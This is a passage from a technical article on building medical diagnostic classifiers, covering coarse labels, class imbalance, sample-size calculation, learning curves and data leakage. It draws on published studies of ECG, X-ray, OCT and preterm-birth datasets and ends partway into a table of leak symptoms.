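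For an ordinary classifier, too, patients who share a label should need the same treatment with the same urgency. BenBassat (2019) points out in *Disease Labeling via Machine Learning* that two patients with the same diagnosis can need different care, and where they do, the label is too coarse for the decision. NSTEMI is much too coarse by this standard. About one in five of the Swedish patients with that code had an occlusion. Patients whose occlusion Queen of Hearts would have missed waited a median of 19 hours from ECG to angiogram, against 2.8 hours for those it would have flagged. High potassium clearly meets the standard, provided that the label comes from the blood test rather than billing codes.

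Developers can sometimes keep both labels. Gustafsson and colleagues classified each heart attack by both ST elevation and occlusion, so they could combine the small classes into STEMI and NSTEMI for hospitals that use those categories, or into occlusion and no occlusion for cardiologists. Keeping both labels takes one more column in the dataset, provided someone fills it in while the angiogram is still available.

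## Why accuracy falls on diseases with few patients, and how many are needed

Even when every training label is correct, a classifier tends to miss the diseases with the fewest patients. This is partly because other classes outnumber them and partly because a small group of patients provides little information, no matter how large the rest of the dataset is. Developers can do a lot to reduce the effect of the imbalance by changing how they train the model or where they set the decision threshold. Having too few patients is harder to fix, and a developer who confuses the two problems can spend months on the wrong remedy.

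### What training does with 16 patients

In the invented dataset of 1,000 patients, 800 are used for training: 720 healthy people, 64 with the more common disease and 16 with the rare one. Training minimises the average loss over these 800 patients. The loss for one patient is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. For most classifiers it is −ln(*q*), where *q* is that probability.

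An untrained model that gives each class a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. It can reduce this to 0.38 without using any blood test results by giving everyone the same probabilities: 90% healthy, 8% more common disease, 2% rare disease. This raises the loss on each of the 16 rare-disease patients from 1.10 to 3.91, but they are only 2% of the patients, so it adds less than 0.06 to the average.

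In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 30 public datasets with two classes of unequal size, not all of them medical, and recorded the accuracy on each class after every pass through the data. Within three passes, the networks got at least 99% of the larger class right. On most datasets, accuracy on the smaller class fell to 0% before it began to climb, and the loss on that class rose. On three balanced datasets, both classes improved together.

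By the end of training, the networks classified every training case correctly in both classes, but on new data they did much worse on the smaller class than on the larger one. This is overfitting, so a perfect training score on a rare class is almost no evidence that a network will recognize new cases.

### Where borderline patients end up

A classifier also learns how common each class is in its training data, known as the prior. Suppose a patient's blood tests are ten times as typical of the rare disease as of good health. The training data contain 45 healthy people for every patient with the rare disease, so the odds are 45 to 10 in favour of healthy (ignoring the more common disease for simplicity). The model should give the rare disease a probability of about 18%, and a rule that picks the most likely class will label the patient healthy. If the model had been trained on equal numbers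 of healthy people and patients with the rare disease, that probability would be 91%.

The 18% is the right probability if the classifier is used on patients in the same proportions as in training. The error then comes from a decision rule that counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, although missing the disease is much worse. Lowering the decision threshold fixes this without changing the model. The 18% is wrong when the training proportions come from how the data were collected, as with the skin images that include 58 moles for each dermatofibroma, because the model has then learned a prior that doesn't match any clinic.

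### What 16 patients cannot show

Having few patients also causes problems unrelated to how the loss is calculated. Diseases vary from patient to patient, so a small group may leave out whole forms of a disease. If one patient in 20 has an unusual form, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 training patients has it. With 160 patients, the chance is about 3 in 10,000. The model may also learn a chance pattern in the training patients as if it were a feature of the disease, which is how the gait classifier came to ignore the left foot.

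Overlap between diseases makes this worse. Suppose half of the rare-disease patients have findings that 1% of healthy people also have. In the full dataset, 10 sick people and 9 healthy people then share those findings, and even an ideal classifier with no other information can do little better than chance at telling them apart. With equal class sizes, the same overlap would barely matter. The exact boundary between the two groups, which the classifier most needs to learn, also depends on a handful of patients.

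An uneven class ratio does little harm when the classes don't overlap. One of the 30 datasets that Mustapha and colleagues used has 110 cases in its larger class for each case in the smaller, the third-worst ratio among them. The network still learned both classes at the same pace and recognised both in new data. The classes in this dataset are almost completely separate, with a silhouette coefficient of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a value near 0 means that the classes overlap. In *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem*, Zhao, Gui and colleagues (2025) review the wider literature and take a similar view, that overlap hurts classifiers more than imbalance does.

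### Twenty cases are few at any ratio

Suppose a blood value is higher on average in rare-disease patients, and the classifier has to learn how much higher. The uncertainty of that estimate, as a fraction of the ordinary spread between patients, is √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* is the number of rare-disease patients and *b* the number of others.

| Rare-disease patients | Other patients | Ratio | Uncertainty of the difference |
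|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 to 1 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 980 | 49 to 1 | 0.226 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 5,000 to 1 | 0.224 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 49 to 1 | 0.071 |

Perfect balance gives the worst result in the table because it discards useful data from 960 healthy people. Beyond a few hundred healthy people, adding more improves the result by almost nothing. Including ten times as many rare-disease patients, while keeping the ratio at 49 healthy people per patient, cuts the uncertainty by about two thirds.

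*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the explanatory paper for one reporting guideline, defines the effective sample size of a study with a yes-or-no outcome as the size of the smaller outcome group. The invented dataset therefore has an effective size of 20 for the rare disease.

Results from the networks of Mustapha and colleagues give some direct support. A mammography dataset and a set of bacterial proteins had about the same degree of overlap (silhouette coefficients of 0.45 and 0.46). The mammography data were more imbalanced (42 to 1 against 36 to 1), but the network went through an early phase of ignoring the smaller class only on the protein data, which have seven cases in that class. This is one pair of datasets that differ in many other ways, so the comparison is more an illustration than proof.

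Sadeghsalehi's gait study shows the same pattern in a clinical setting. The classifier found a third of the Parkinson's recordings at a specificity of 94.5%, even though it was trained with a weighted loss, which makes each error on the smaller class count for more. The test set had fewer than three healthy people for each one with Parkinson's disease, a mild imbalance compared with 58 to 1 in the skin images, although Sadeghsalehi presents the result as an example of the problems class imbalance causes.

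The paper gives the Parkinson's group as 143 people, which can't be right, because its four groups would then add up to 307 people in a dataset of 260. The 15% test set had four patients, which implies about 27 in total and about 19 in the 70% training set. Weighting can make 19 patients count as much as 51 healthy people, but it can't give the classifier more examples of how walking varies among people with Parkinson's disease. On the same study's harder task, telling Parkinson's disease from stroke, the ratio was 7 to 4 and the AUROC was 0.66, against 0.82 for telling Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The two test sets had only 11 and 15 people, though, so the difference could easily be chance.

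### Imbalance in emergency and intensive care records

*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) is the broadest test of imbalance on hospital records. It used about 425,000 emergency visits to one Boston hospital and about 200,000 intensive care stays from many American hospitals. The seven prediction tasks included the main diagnosis at discharge and where the patient went next. The study compared 18 configurations. Sixteen came from training three types of decision-tree model and one neural network, TabNet, on these records, each without class weights and with three weighting schemes. The other two were TabPFN and TabICL, models for tables that were already trained on other data.

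Their main measure was macro F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and positive predictive value, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across classes. The invented classifier has an F1 of 0.98 for healthy people, 0.75 for the more common disease and 0.29 for the rare one. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.67, while its accuracy is 94.5%.

Macro F1 generally fell as imbalance grew, in both databases and by all three measures of imbalance. It fell most steeply for the main diagnosis, which has many rare labels, and more gently when diagnoses were merged into broad groups. Among the models, TabNet's score dropped most sharply. TabPFN and TabICL ranked best on the Boston data, while XGBoost, a tree-based method, ranked best on the intensive care data. Models without class weights often did as well as weighted ones.

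Brima and Atemkeng provide solid evidence that rare classes reduce performance in real records, but their results don't show whether the class ratio or the number of patients per class is responsible. They varied the imbalance by changing the minimum number of patients a class needed to stay in the dataset. Lowering the minimum lets in rarer diagnoses, which makes the ratio more extreme, makes the smallest classes smaller and increases the number of classes the model must tell apart. Any of these three changes would lower macro F1. Separating their effects would require removing healthy patients while keeping the rare-disease patients fixed, and then shrinking all classes together at a fixed ratio.

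### Two million patients, and still a weak spot

Imbalance is not the only cause of low accuracy on diseases with few patients, because a much larger dataset with the same ratios helps a lot, though not for every disease. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian collection of 2,735,269 ECGs from 2,093,807 adults, to which cardiologists had attached one or more of 66 labels. The team trained a neural network on these ECGs with an ordinary unweighted loss and tested it on 8,475 other patients whose ECGs several cardiologists had read.

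The relevant measure here is AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, also known as average precision. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the prevalence, which is almost zero for a rare disease.

| Label | Share of test ECGs | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 40.1% | 0.931 |
| Left bundle branch block | 2.6% | 0.944 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2.1% | 0.950 |
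| ST-elevation myocardial infarction | 0.4% | 0.664 |
| Isorhythmic atrioventricular dissociation | 0.3% | 0.085 |

Normal ECGs outnumber atrial fibrillation by 26 to 1 in the training data, yet the network does slightly better on atrial fibrillation. The imbalance doesn't prevent this because the network has 52,513 examples of a fairly distinctive rhythm to learn from. The labels in the last two rows are about equally rare in the test set, but their scores are very different. In isorhythmic dissociation, the upper and lower chambers of the heart beat independently at nearly the same rate, so a tracing of a few seconds can look close to normal.

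Abreu and colleagues offer three reasons for the low scores, and think that more than one applies. First, AUPRC is fragile when a class has few positives. About 25 test ECGs show isorhythmic dissociation, and a model that found 20 of them with a specificity of 99% would also raise about 85 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 19%. Second, some labels are hard to read from the tracing because the signs are subtle, come and go, or resemble those of another label. Third, few cardiologists have seen enough cases of the rarest labels to agree on them reliably, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Agreement between pairs of cardiologists was high overall (a median kappa of at least 0.90 for 50 of the 66 labels), but for the rarest labels it often could not be calculated because the two had no positive case in common.

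More patients would help with scarcity and a clearer definition would help with disagreement, but no amount of ECG data would help if the sign doesn't appear in the ECG. The network also gave some rare labels tiny probabilities. For isorhythmic dissociation and two others, the thresholds that worked best on the validation data detected no true cases in the test data. The thresholds that did detect some were several orders of magnitude lower, an extreme example of the learned prior lowering the predicted probabilities.

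### What a long-tailed benchmark can measure

A long-tailed dataset has a few common classes and many rare ones. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on such data. Teams trained models on 142,928 chest X-rays from Spain, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The models then had to detect 30 findings in 1,400 X-rays that radiologists had labelled. The scores below are average precision, averaged over the findings in each frequency group.

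| Frequency of the finding | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Team E | Team F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

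The teams described by Dong and colleagues clearly did worse on moderately common findings than on common ones, even though nearly all of them used a loss function designed for uneven classes. Some of the drop is built into the measure, since the chance level of average precision falls with prevalence. But the winning team did far better on very rare findings than on moderately common ones, which does not fit Dong and colleagues' statement that performance consistently falls as findings get rarer.

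The scores for individual findings show why that last row is unreliable. A finding that occurs in fewer than one X-ray in 1,000 will appear about once in a test of 1,400. When the test contains a single positive image, average precision is 1 divided by that image's position in the model's ranking. The six teams' scores for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung) were 1.000, 0.167, 0.013, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.003. These match what one image would produce if the models had ranked it 1st, 6th, 77th and so on, down to somewhere past 280th.

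The six findings in the very rare group decided the competition. Team A beat team B by 0.585 to 0.483 on the average of all 30 findings, and about 0.100 of that 0.102 lead came from those six. The teams were nearly level on the other 24. Team A may really be better at detecting the very rare findings, but a handful of X-rays is too few to show it.

The very rare group also includes the azygos lobe, a harmless variant in which an extra fold marks off part of the right lung. The best three teams scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on it, while no team scored above 0.13 on "mass" or 0.22 on curvature of the upper spine. Like the ECG results, this suggests that rarity lowers accuracy much less when a finding looks distinctive.

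### Estimating the number from a formula

The old rule of thumb is to have ten patients with the disease for every predictor in the model, so 20 cases would be enough for two predictors. Later work showed that the right number depends on the strength of the predictors, among other things, and Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, proposed calculating it. Their criteria apply to logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a fitted number (a parameter), adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

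The main criterion limits overfitting. An overfitted model gives probabilities that are too extreme, and the shrinkage factor *S* describes by how much. A target of *S* = 0.9 accepts predictions about 10% too extreme. The number of patients is then

*n* = *k* / ((*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*²/*S*))

where *k* is the number of parameters and *R*² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much better the model is expected to fit than one that gives every patient the same probability.

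The review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* contains an example with 19 parameters, a disease that 18.5% of patients have, and an expected *R*² of 0.356. Here 1 − 0.356/0.9 is 0.604, the natural logarithm of that is −0.503, and multiplying by −0.1 gives 0.0503. Dividing the 19 parameters by 0.0503 gives a required sample of 378 patients.

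Two more criteria apply. The fit in the training data should exceed the true fit by no more than 5% of the maximum possible *R*², which is 0.616 at this prevalence. The same formula with *S* = 0.356 / (0.356 + 0.05 × 0.616) = 0.920 gives 488 patients. The model should also estimate the overall share of patients with the disease to within five percentage points, which requires (1.96/0.05)² × 0.185 × 0.815 = 232 patients. The study needs the largest of the sample sizes, which is 488 patients, 91 of them with the disease.

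For the rare disease in the invented dataset, which 2% of patients have, the maximum *R*² is only 0.178. With ten parameters, the requirement depends heavily on how good the developers expect the model to be:

| Expected *R*², as a share of the maximum | Patients needed | Of whom with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3,320 | 66 |
| 30% | 1,635 | 33 |
| 50% | 1,068 | 21 |

In the first row, each parameter requires 332 patients, so the 800 training patients can support two. The criterion for the disease's overall share needs adjusting by hand when the disease is this rare. A margin of error of five percentage points requires only 31 patients, but it is useless when the share is 2%. A margin of half a point requires 3,012. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Pate, Riley and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the criteria for models that choose among several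 diseases at once.

The last row of the table, where 21 cases appear to be enough, is the least trustworthy. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of datasets with ten predictors and diseases affecting 5%, 10% or 20% of patients. For each situation, they searched for the smallest dataset that kept the average calibration slope (which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too timid) at 0.9 or more, with no more than a 20% chance of a slope below 0.8. The formula's estimate was close to that size when the AUROC was moderate, but it fell increasingly short as the AUROC rose and was far too low at 0.90.

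This probably happens because, with strong predictors and few cases, some combination of predictors separates the sick from the healthy almost perfectly by luck, and the fitted parameters become very large. The review's example, with an expected *R*² of 58% of the maximum, may well be affected. The formula is still useful as a lower limit, since a dataset that fails it is certainly too small. According to Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, most published models still come from datasets that are too small.

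### Drawing a learning curve for each disease

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training patients and can be drawn for any kind of model. Abreu and colleagues drew one for CODE-II by training the network on samples of 1,000 to 1,050,000 patients. The average AUROC over all labels rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. Between 15,000 patients and the full dataset, it rose only from 0.951 to 0.978, but the average AUPRC rose from 0.410 to 0.561, so the additional patients still helped. If the 15,000-patient sample had the same proportion of each label as the full dataset, only about 20 of its patients had a STEMI label.

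Developers can see which of the 66 labels still need patients by drawing a separate learning curve for each disease instead of averaging over all of them, and this takes no extra data. They train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the patients with the rare disease, repeat each step with several random selections, and test every version on the same unseen patients. They then plot sensitivity or AUPRC for that disease against its number of training patients. A curve that is still rising suggests that the disease has too few training patients. If the curve is flat at a low level, the problem is more likely to be the inputs or the labels, and collecting more of the same data would not help. For isorhythmic dissociation, such a curve would help distinguish between the three explanations.

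Extrapolating a learning curve to larger samples is much less reliable than reading it within the range already measured. The usual method fits an inverse power law, in which the error after training on *n* patients is *c* + *b* × *n*^(−*d*) and never falls below *c*. Suppose a classifier misses 60% of patients with a disease after training on 25 of them, 48% after 50 and 40% after 100, and the developers want to miss no more than 25%. A curve with *c* = 20%, *b* = 2 and *d* = 0.5 fits these points exactly and predicts that they will need 1,600 patients. A curve with *c* = 0 and *d* = 0.29 fits to within one percentage point and predicts about 500. Measurements on a small dataset are not precise enough to distinguish the two curves. Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that extrapolation from pilot data gave mixed results, and that adding similar data from outside improved them.

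They also distinguish between two sample-size criteria that developers tend to confuse. The first requires enough patients for models to reach the target performance on average, and the second requires enough for a given share of models, say 80%, to reach it. A hospital will train on one dataset and use one model, so the second, stricter criterion makes more sense. On a learning curve, this means reading the 20th percentile of the repeated runs instead of their mean.

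### Why deep networks escape both methods

The formula depends on the number of parameters, and deep networks have too many for it to give a usable answer. The four sensor branches of Sadeghsalehi's network have about 630,000. At 20 patients per parameter, as in the review's example, the formula gives over 12 million people, and the network was trained on roughly 70. It overfitted less than the parameter count implies, as networks generally do, because stopping the training early, randomly switching off parts of the network and starting from a network trained on other data all limit what it can memorise. Nobody has a reliable way to convert those limits into an equivalent number of parameters. The formula can still set a minimum. If 20 cases are too few for a logistic regression on ten blood values, a network that has to find its own features in raw images or signals, without help from other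 data, is unlikely to work with fewer.

Learning curves don't depend on the parameter count, but for neural networks they are noisy and take a lot of computation. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting values and the order of the patients are random. In CODE-II, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was widest at the smallest sizes, which are the sizes available to developers working on rare diseases. Shamsutdinova and colleagues expect models this unstable to need more data to perform well reliably. The best settings also change with the amount of data, so a curve drawn with fixed settings can make a small dataset look worse than it is. A curve from a network trained from scratch also doesn't apply to one that starts from a large ECG or image model. With 20 patients, developers can plot points at 5, 10 and 20, but each point is uncertain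 and they need to know how the model would perform with more than 20.

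## Splitting the data so that no answers leak into the test

Developers can trust a test score only if the test patients are new to the classifier. Data leakage occurs when information about those patients or their diagnoses reaches the model before the test. It raises the score without improving the classifier. Small and uneven datasets are especially prone to leakage because their developers try hardest to get more out of the data, by cutting one scan into many images, copying rare cases or trying dozens of settings.

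Leakage is also hard to detect by reading a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined studies that predict civil wars and concluded that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. They also sorted the cases of leakage they found across many sciences into eight types.

### The order of the steps

Most of the protection comes from doing things in the right order. For the invented dataset of 1,000 patients (900 healthy, 80 with the more common disease, 20 with the rare one), the order is:

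1. Group the records by patient. All of one person's scans, visits and recordings belong together, along with any copies of them.
2. Divide the patients, rather than the records, into a training part and a test part, with the same share of each disease in both (stratification).
3. Put the test part away. Nobody plots it or scores a model on it until the model is final.
4. Work out everything the model depends on from the training part alone: the averages for scaling, the values that fill gaps, the choice of features and any resampling.
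5. Choose the settings by cross-validation inside the training part, redoing step 4 from scratch each time the training patients change.
6. Score the final model once on the test patients, in their natural proportions.

Without stratification, a random 10% test set would contain none of the 20 rare patients about 12% of the time.

Feature selection is the part of step 4 that developers most easily do too early. Suppose they have 20 sick people, 20 healthy people and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the disease. About 50 of the measurements will differ between the groups at the 5% significance level by chance. If the developers pick those 50 using all 40 people and then split the data, the chance differences will carry over into the test people, and a classifier can score well on noise. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* shows that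 the effect can be large on real scan data and grows with the number of features per patient.

### Keeping each patient on one side

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build a stack of cross-section images of the retina or other tissue. Neighbouring images can be about 18 micrometres apart and look nearly identical, even in their noise. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained one network design on public OCT collections, splitting the data first by image and then by patient or scan volume.

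| Collection | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by patient or volume |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Retina, Srinivasan | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Retina, Kermany, version 2 | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Retina, Kermany, version 3 | 73.8% | 67.1% |

Tampu and colleagues suggest that the breast task was easier, which left less room for the leak to raise the score. Version 2 of the Kermany collection came with a ready-made test set that overlapped with the training set by 92%. The network scored 91.1% on it.

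A dataset can still contain duplicates after its curator says they have been removed. In February 2026, a popular collection of 7,200 brain MRI images was released in a new version, supposedly free of duplicates. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) searched it for copies, including mirrored and rotated ones, and traced images back to their original collections to recover patient identities. Of the 1,600 test images, 1,269 had a copy in the training set. Only 87 had neither a copy nor a known patient in the training set, although an earlier, less thorough version of the audit had found 832 such images. Grouping images by patient as well as by duplicate lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Because the groups varied widely in size, with the largest containing 84 images, the team used stratified group k-fold, which keeps groups whole and balances the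 classes as well as it can.

Leakage usually shows up as a score that is implausibly high for the problem. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* describes a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from short segments of brain-wave recordings with 99.8% accuracy when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. The 27 that clearly split the data by person had accuracies of 66% to 90%, and the six at high risk of leakage had accuracies of 95% to 99%. Those six may also differ from the others in other ways, but in one study that tested both methods, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the data were split by person.

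Heat maps of the image regions a network relies on can also reveal a leak. In *More slices, less truth* (2022), networks that classified heart MRI images relied mostly on the structures around the heart, at least in the images they got most wrong. Those structures can identify the person without showing the disease.

### Cross-validation, and tuning without peeking

A 20% test set contains only four of the 20 rare patients, whereas cross-validation tests on all 20. The developers divide the patients into, say, five equal parts (folds), train a model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. Each patient's prediction therefore comes from a model trained without that patient.

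Researchers tend to overestimate a classifier's performance when they use the same folds to choose its settings and to test it. Suppose they try 20 settings on data that includes 20 patients with the rare diagnosis, and each setting would detect half of such patients in the long run. If the settings' chance errors are independent, the best one will detect about 14 of the 20. Reporting that result gives a sensitivity of 70% for a classifier whose real sensitivity is 50%.

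*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) tested how much cross-validation overestimates performance on 32 datasets from radiomics, which turns scans into hundreds or thousands of numerical features. The study held out half of each dataset until the end. When ordinary five-fold cross-validation was used both to choose the models and to estimate their performance, it estimated an average AUROC of 0.754, but the chosen models scored 0.662 on the held-out half. The worst variant of cross-validation overestimated by 0.128. On 110 other datasets with few features per record, ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased. Radiomics looks more like a rare-disease project than those datasets do, since it has many features, few patients and a weak signal.

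Nested cross-validation removes nearly all of the bias. In the invented dataset, the developers hold out one outer fold of 200 patients, four of them from the rare class. They run a second, four-fold cross-validation on the other 800 patients, 16 of them from the rare class, to choose the settings. They then retrain on all 800 with those settings, score the 200, and repeat the process for each of the other outer folds. In the radiomics comparison, the nested estimate and the score on the hidden half were both 0.662.

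The nested score estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing settings and training performs, because each outer round may pick different settings. To get a usable model, the developers run an ordinary cross-validation on all the patients, then train once more on all of them with the best-scoring settings. Nested cross-validation takes more computing time, since five outer and ten inner folds require 50 models for each setting instead of five.

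Many researchers do not keep their test data separate. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, examined 71 studies of methods for uneven data. In 35 of them, the researchers had chosen settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. This share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021.

### When a fold would hold one or two rare patients

With 20 patients in the rare class, ten folds would leave two in each, so the sensitivity in any fold could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The simplest fix is to use fewer folds. The developers should also count hits and misses over all folds together and calculate one sensitivity from all 20 patients, instead of averaging ten percentages based on two patients each. Pooling works for counts, but less well for the AUROC, because scores from different models may not be on the same scale.

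Repeating cross-validation with new random splits shows how much the result depends on the split. It doesn't add patients, so ten repeats on a dataset of 20 people still test only those 20.

With eight patients who have the rare disease, each inner fold would hold one or two of them, and choosing settings on those folds would be close to random. It is better to fix the settings beforehand, from defaults or earlier work. Ordinary cross-validation is then enough, because the settings were not chosen using the same data. With three or four patients, no way of splitting can give a useful estimate of sensitivity, and describing each case individually is more honest. Merging the disease with a related one is also an option if doctors would treat both alike.

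### Copying the rare class before the split

Suppose a developer has 900 healthy records and only 20 patients in the rare class, and balances the classes by copying each rare patient's record until it appears 45 times. If the developer then sets aside 20% of all the records as a test set, it will include about 180 rare ones. Each of these has 44 identical copies, and the chance that all 44 also landed in the test set is practically zero, so the model has already trained on every rare patient in the test. A classifier that merely memorised those 20 people would show a sensitivity of 100%, even if it found only one in four new patients in the rare class.

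The copying also raises the proportion of rare cases in the test set, which inflates the positive predictive value even if the classifier has memorised no patients. The invented classifier from earlier found one of four rare patients and raised two false alarms among 196 other people, so its positive predictive value was 33%. If the test set had 180 rare records instead of four, with the same sensitivity and the same two false alarms, the positive predictive value would be 45 out of 47, or 96%.

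SMOTE creates artificial rare-class records between existing ones. If it is applied before the split, some of the new records lie close to patients who end up in the test set, a leak that is less obvious than exact copies. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, tested this on 10,000 random points, a tenth of which they labelled positive at random, so there was no real pattern to learn. The AUROC was 0.48 with SMOTE after the split and 0.95 with SMOTE before it.

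Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that oversampling 15 real radiomics datasets before cross-validation inflated the AUROC by up to 0.34, and that the inflation was larger when the classes were more uneven. Discarding healthy records before the split biased the AUROC by at most 0.042, since it creates no duplicate or near-duplicate records. Scaling all the data before the split is formally a leak too, but Demircioğlu did so in this study, citing evidence that it adds little bias.

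### Eleven studies of preterm birth

The best-documented case of leakage concerns electrohysterography, which records the electrical activity of the womb through patches on the abdomen. A public dataset has recordings from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Predicting preterm birth is an unsolved problem, yet many studies reported near-perfect results on these data.

Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies that used the dataset. Eight had tested on a subset balanced by hand, two had cut recordings into segments that could end up in both the training and test sets, and 11 had apparently oversampled the data before splitting it. Only three had a sound evaluation. One of those three reached 89% accuracy on a selection of recordings, but always predicting a term birth would have scored 86% on the same selection.

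The team then rebuilt the 11 oversampling studies. Seven of them had reported an AUROC, from 0.89 to 0.99. With oversampling before the split, the rebuilt versions scored 0.92 to 0.99. With the split first and the same oversampling method applied only to the training data, all 11 fell to between 0.47 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Without oversampling they scored between 0.43 and 0.58. (Intharah and colleagues put the number of collapsed studies at more than 20, but the team reran 11.)

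The rebuilt versions are not exact because some papers left out details, which the team filled in as favourably as it could. But in all 11 cases it could get close to the published figures only by making the mistake, which is about the strongest evidence possible without the original code. A reviewer of the paper called the errors quite obvious, yet peer reviewers had repeatedly let them through, sometimes at prominent journals.

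### How often it happens

To check whether the problems in preterm birth research were typical of the wider literature, Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample from 14,738 papers identified as applying existing resampling methods to a practical problem. They sought 150 full texts, obtained 116, and confirmed that 110 were applications.

| Practice | Papers out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Resampled the training data only | 41 |
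| Resampled everything before splitting | 46 |
| Did not say | 23 |
| Scored the model on resampled test data | 46 |
| Reported accuracy | 92 |
| Reported AUROC | 48 |
| Reported AUPRC | 2 |
| Assessed calibration | 2 |
| Tested on data from another source | 6 |
| Tested prospectively, on new cases as they arrived | 0 |

About 37% of applications resample the data before splitting it, with a range of 26% to 48%, after adjusting for the number of papers in each period. The error shows no clear trend over time. It appeared in 38% of the papers published by the end of 2020, 52% of those from the next three years and 33% of the later ones.

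The papers come from all fields, and medicine is the largest, at 37% of the wider sample. AI agents coded the papers, and the human authors checked 86 of the codes and found no mistakes. In radiomics, Demircioğlu found signs of the same error in only five of 34 papers from 2023, so the rate probably varies a lot between fields. Even the lower rate, about one paper in seven, is a good reason to read the methods section before believing a score on a rare class.

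### Composites built from the answer

Hlali, Ben Yakhlef and El Hazzat (2025), in *Improving Diagnostic Performance on Small and Imbalanced Datasets*, report 99.6% accuracy in the abstract (99.70% in the results) on OCT scans of seven retinal classes. The same network reached 85.9% without their method. The dataset has 2,064 scans, including 1,231 of age-related macular degeneration and only 22 of retinal artery occlusion. Their method joins three scans of the same class into one composite image, which greatly increases the number of examples. The 22 scans of artery occlusion can be combined in 1,540 ways, and the team made 1,540 composites for each class.

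The paper describes an algorithm that takes the whole dataset, sorted by diagnosis, and makes composite images class by class. Five-fold cross-validation then splits the 10,780 finished composites. So the test composites were built using the diagnostic labels, and from the same scans as the training composites.

Each scan of artery occlusion appears in 210 composites. When one of these is in the test fold, about 167 of the others are in training, so the network has already trained on every test scan of this disease many times. The larger classes have nearly the same problem. Filling 1,540 composites takes 4,620 scans, so even the 1,231 scans of macular degeneration appear almost four times each on average.

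Splitting the scans before grouping them in threes would prevent repeats across the training and test sets, but the test groups would still depend on the labels. Nobody can group patients' scans by disease before diagnosing them. The task is also easier when all three scans are guaranteed to share a diagnosis. If a classifier is right on 85.9% of single scans and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three scans of the same class is right about 94.6% of the time, with no improvement to the classifier.

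The 99.6% therefore doesn't measure how well the network would diagnose a new patient, and it isn't comparable with the 85.9%, which comes from a different test. The method might still be somewhat useful for training. A fair trial would split the data by patient, build composites only from the training patients, and test both networks on ordinary scans from the remaining patients.

### Answers hiding among the inputs

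Inputs can include traces of what hospital staff already suspected, as well as the measurements that define a label, and no way of splitting the data removes those traces. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* mentions models that used an antibiotic prescription to predict sepsis and a hospital chaplain's blessing to predict death. Doctors prescribe the antibiotic because they already suspect sepsis.

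Billing codes are a more common source of leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay using codes that staff finalise only after discharge, such as a code for brain death used to predict death in hospital. Two widely used public databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, carry explicit warnings against this. The remedy is to note when each input enters the record and drop any that arrive after the prediction is made.

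### Finding a leak

| Leak | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| Same patient on both sides | Accuracy far above what doctors achieve, and a sharp drop after splitting by patient |
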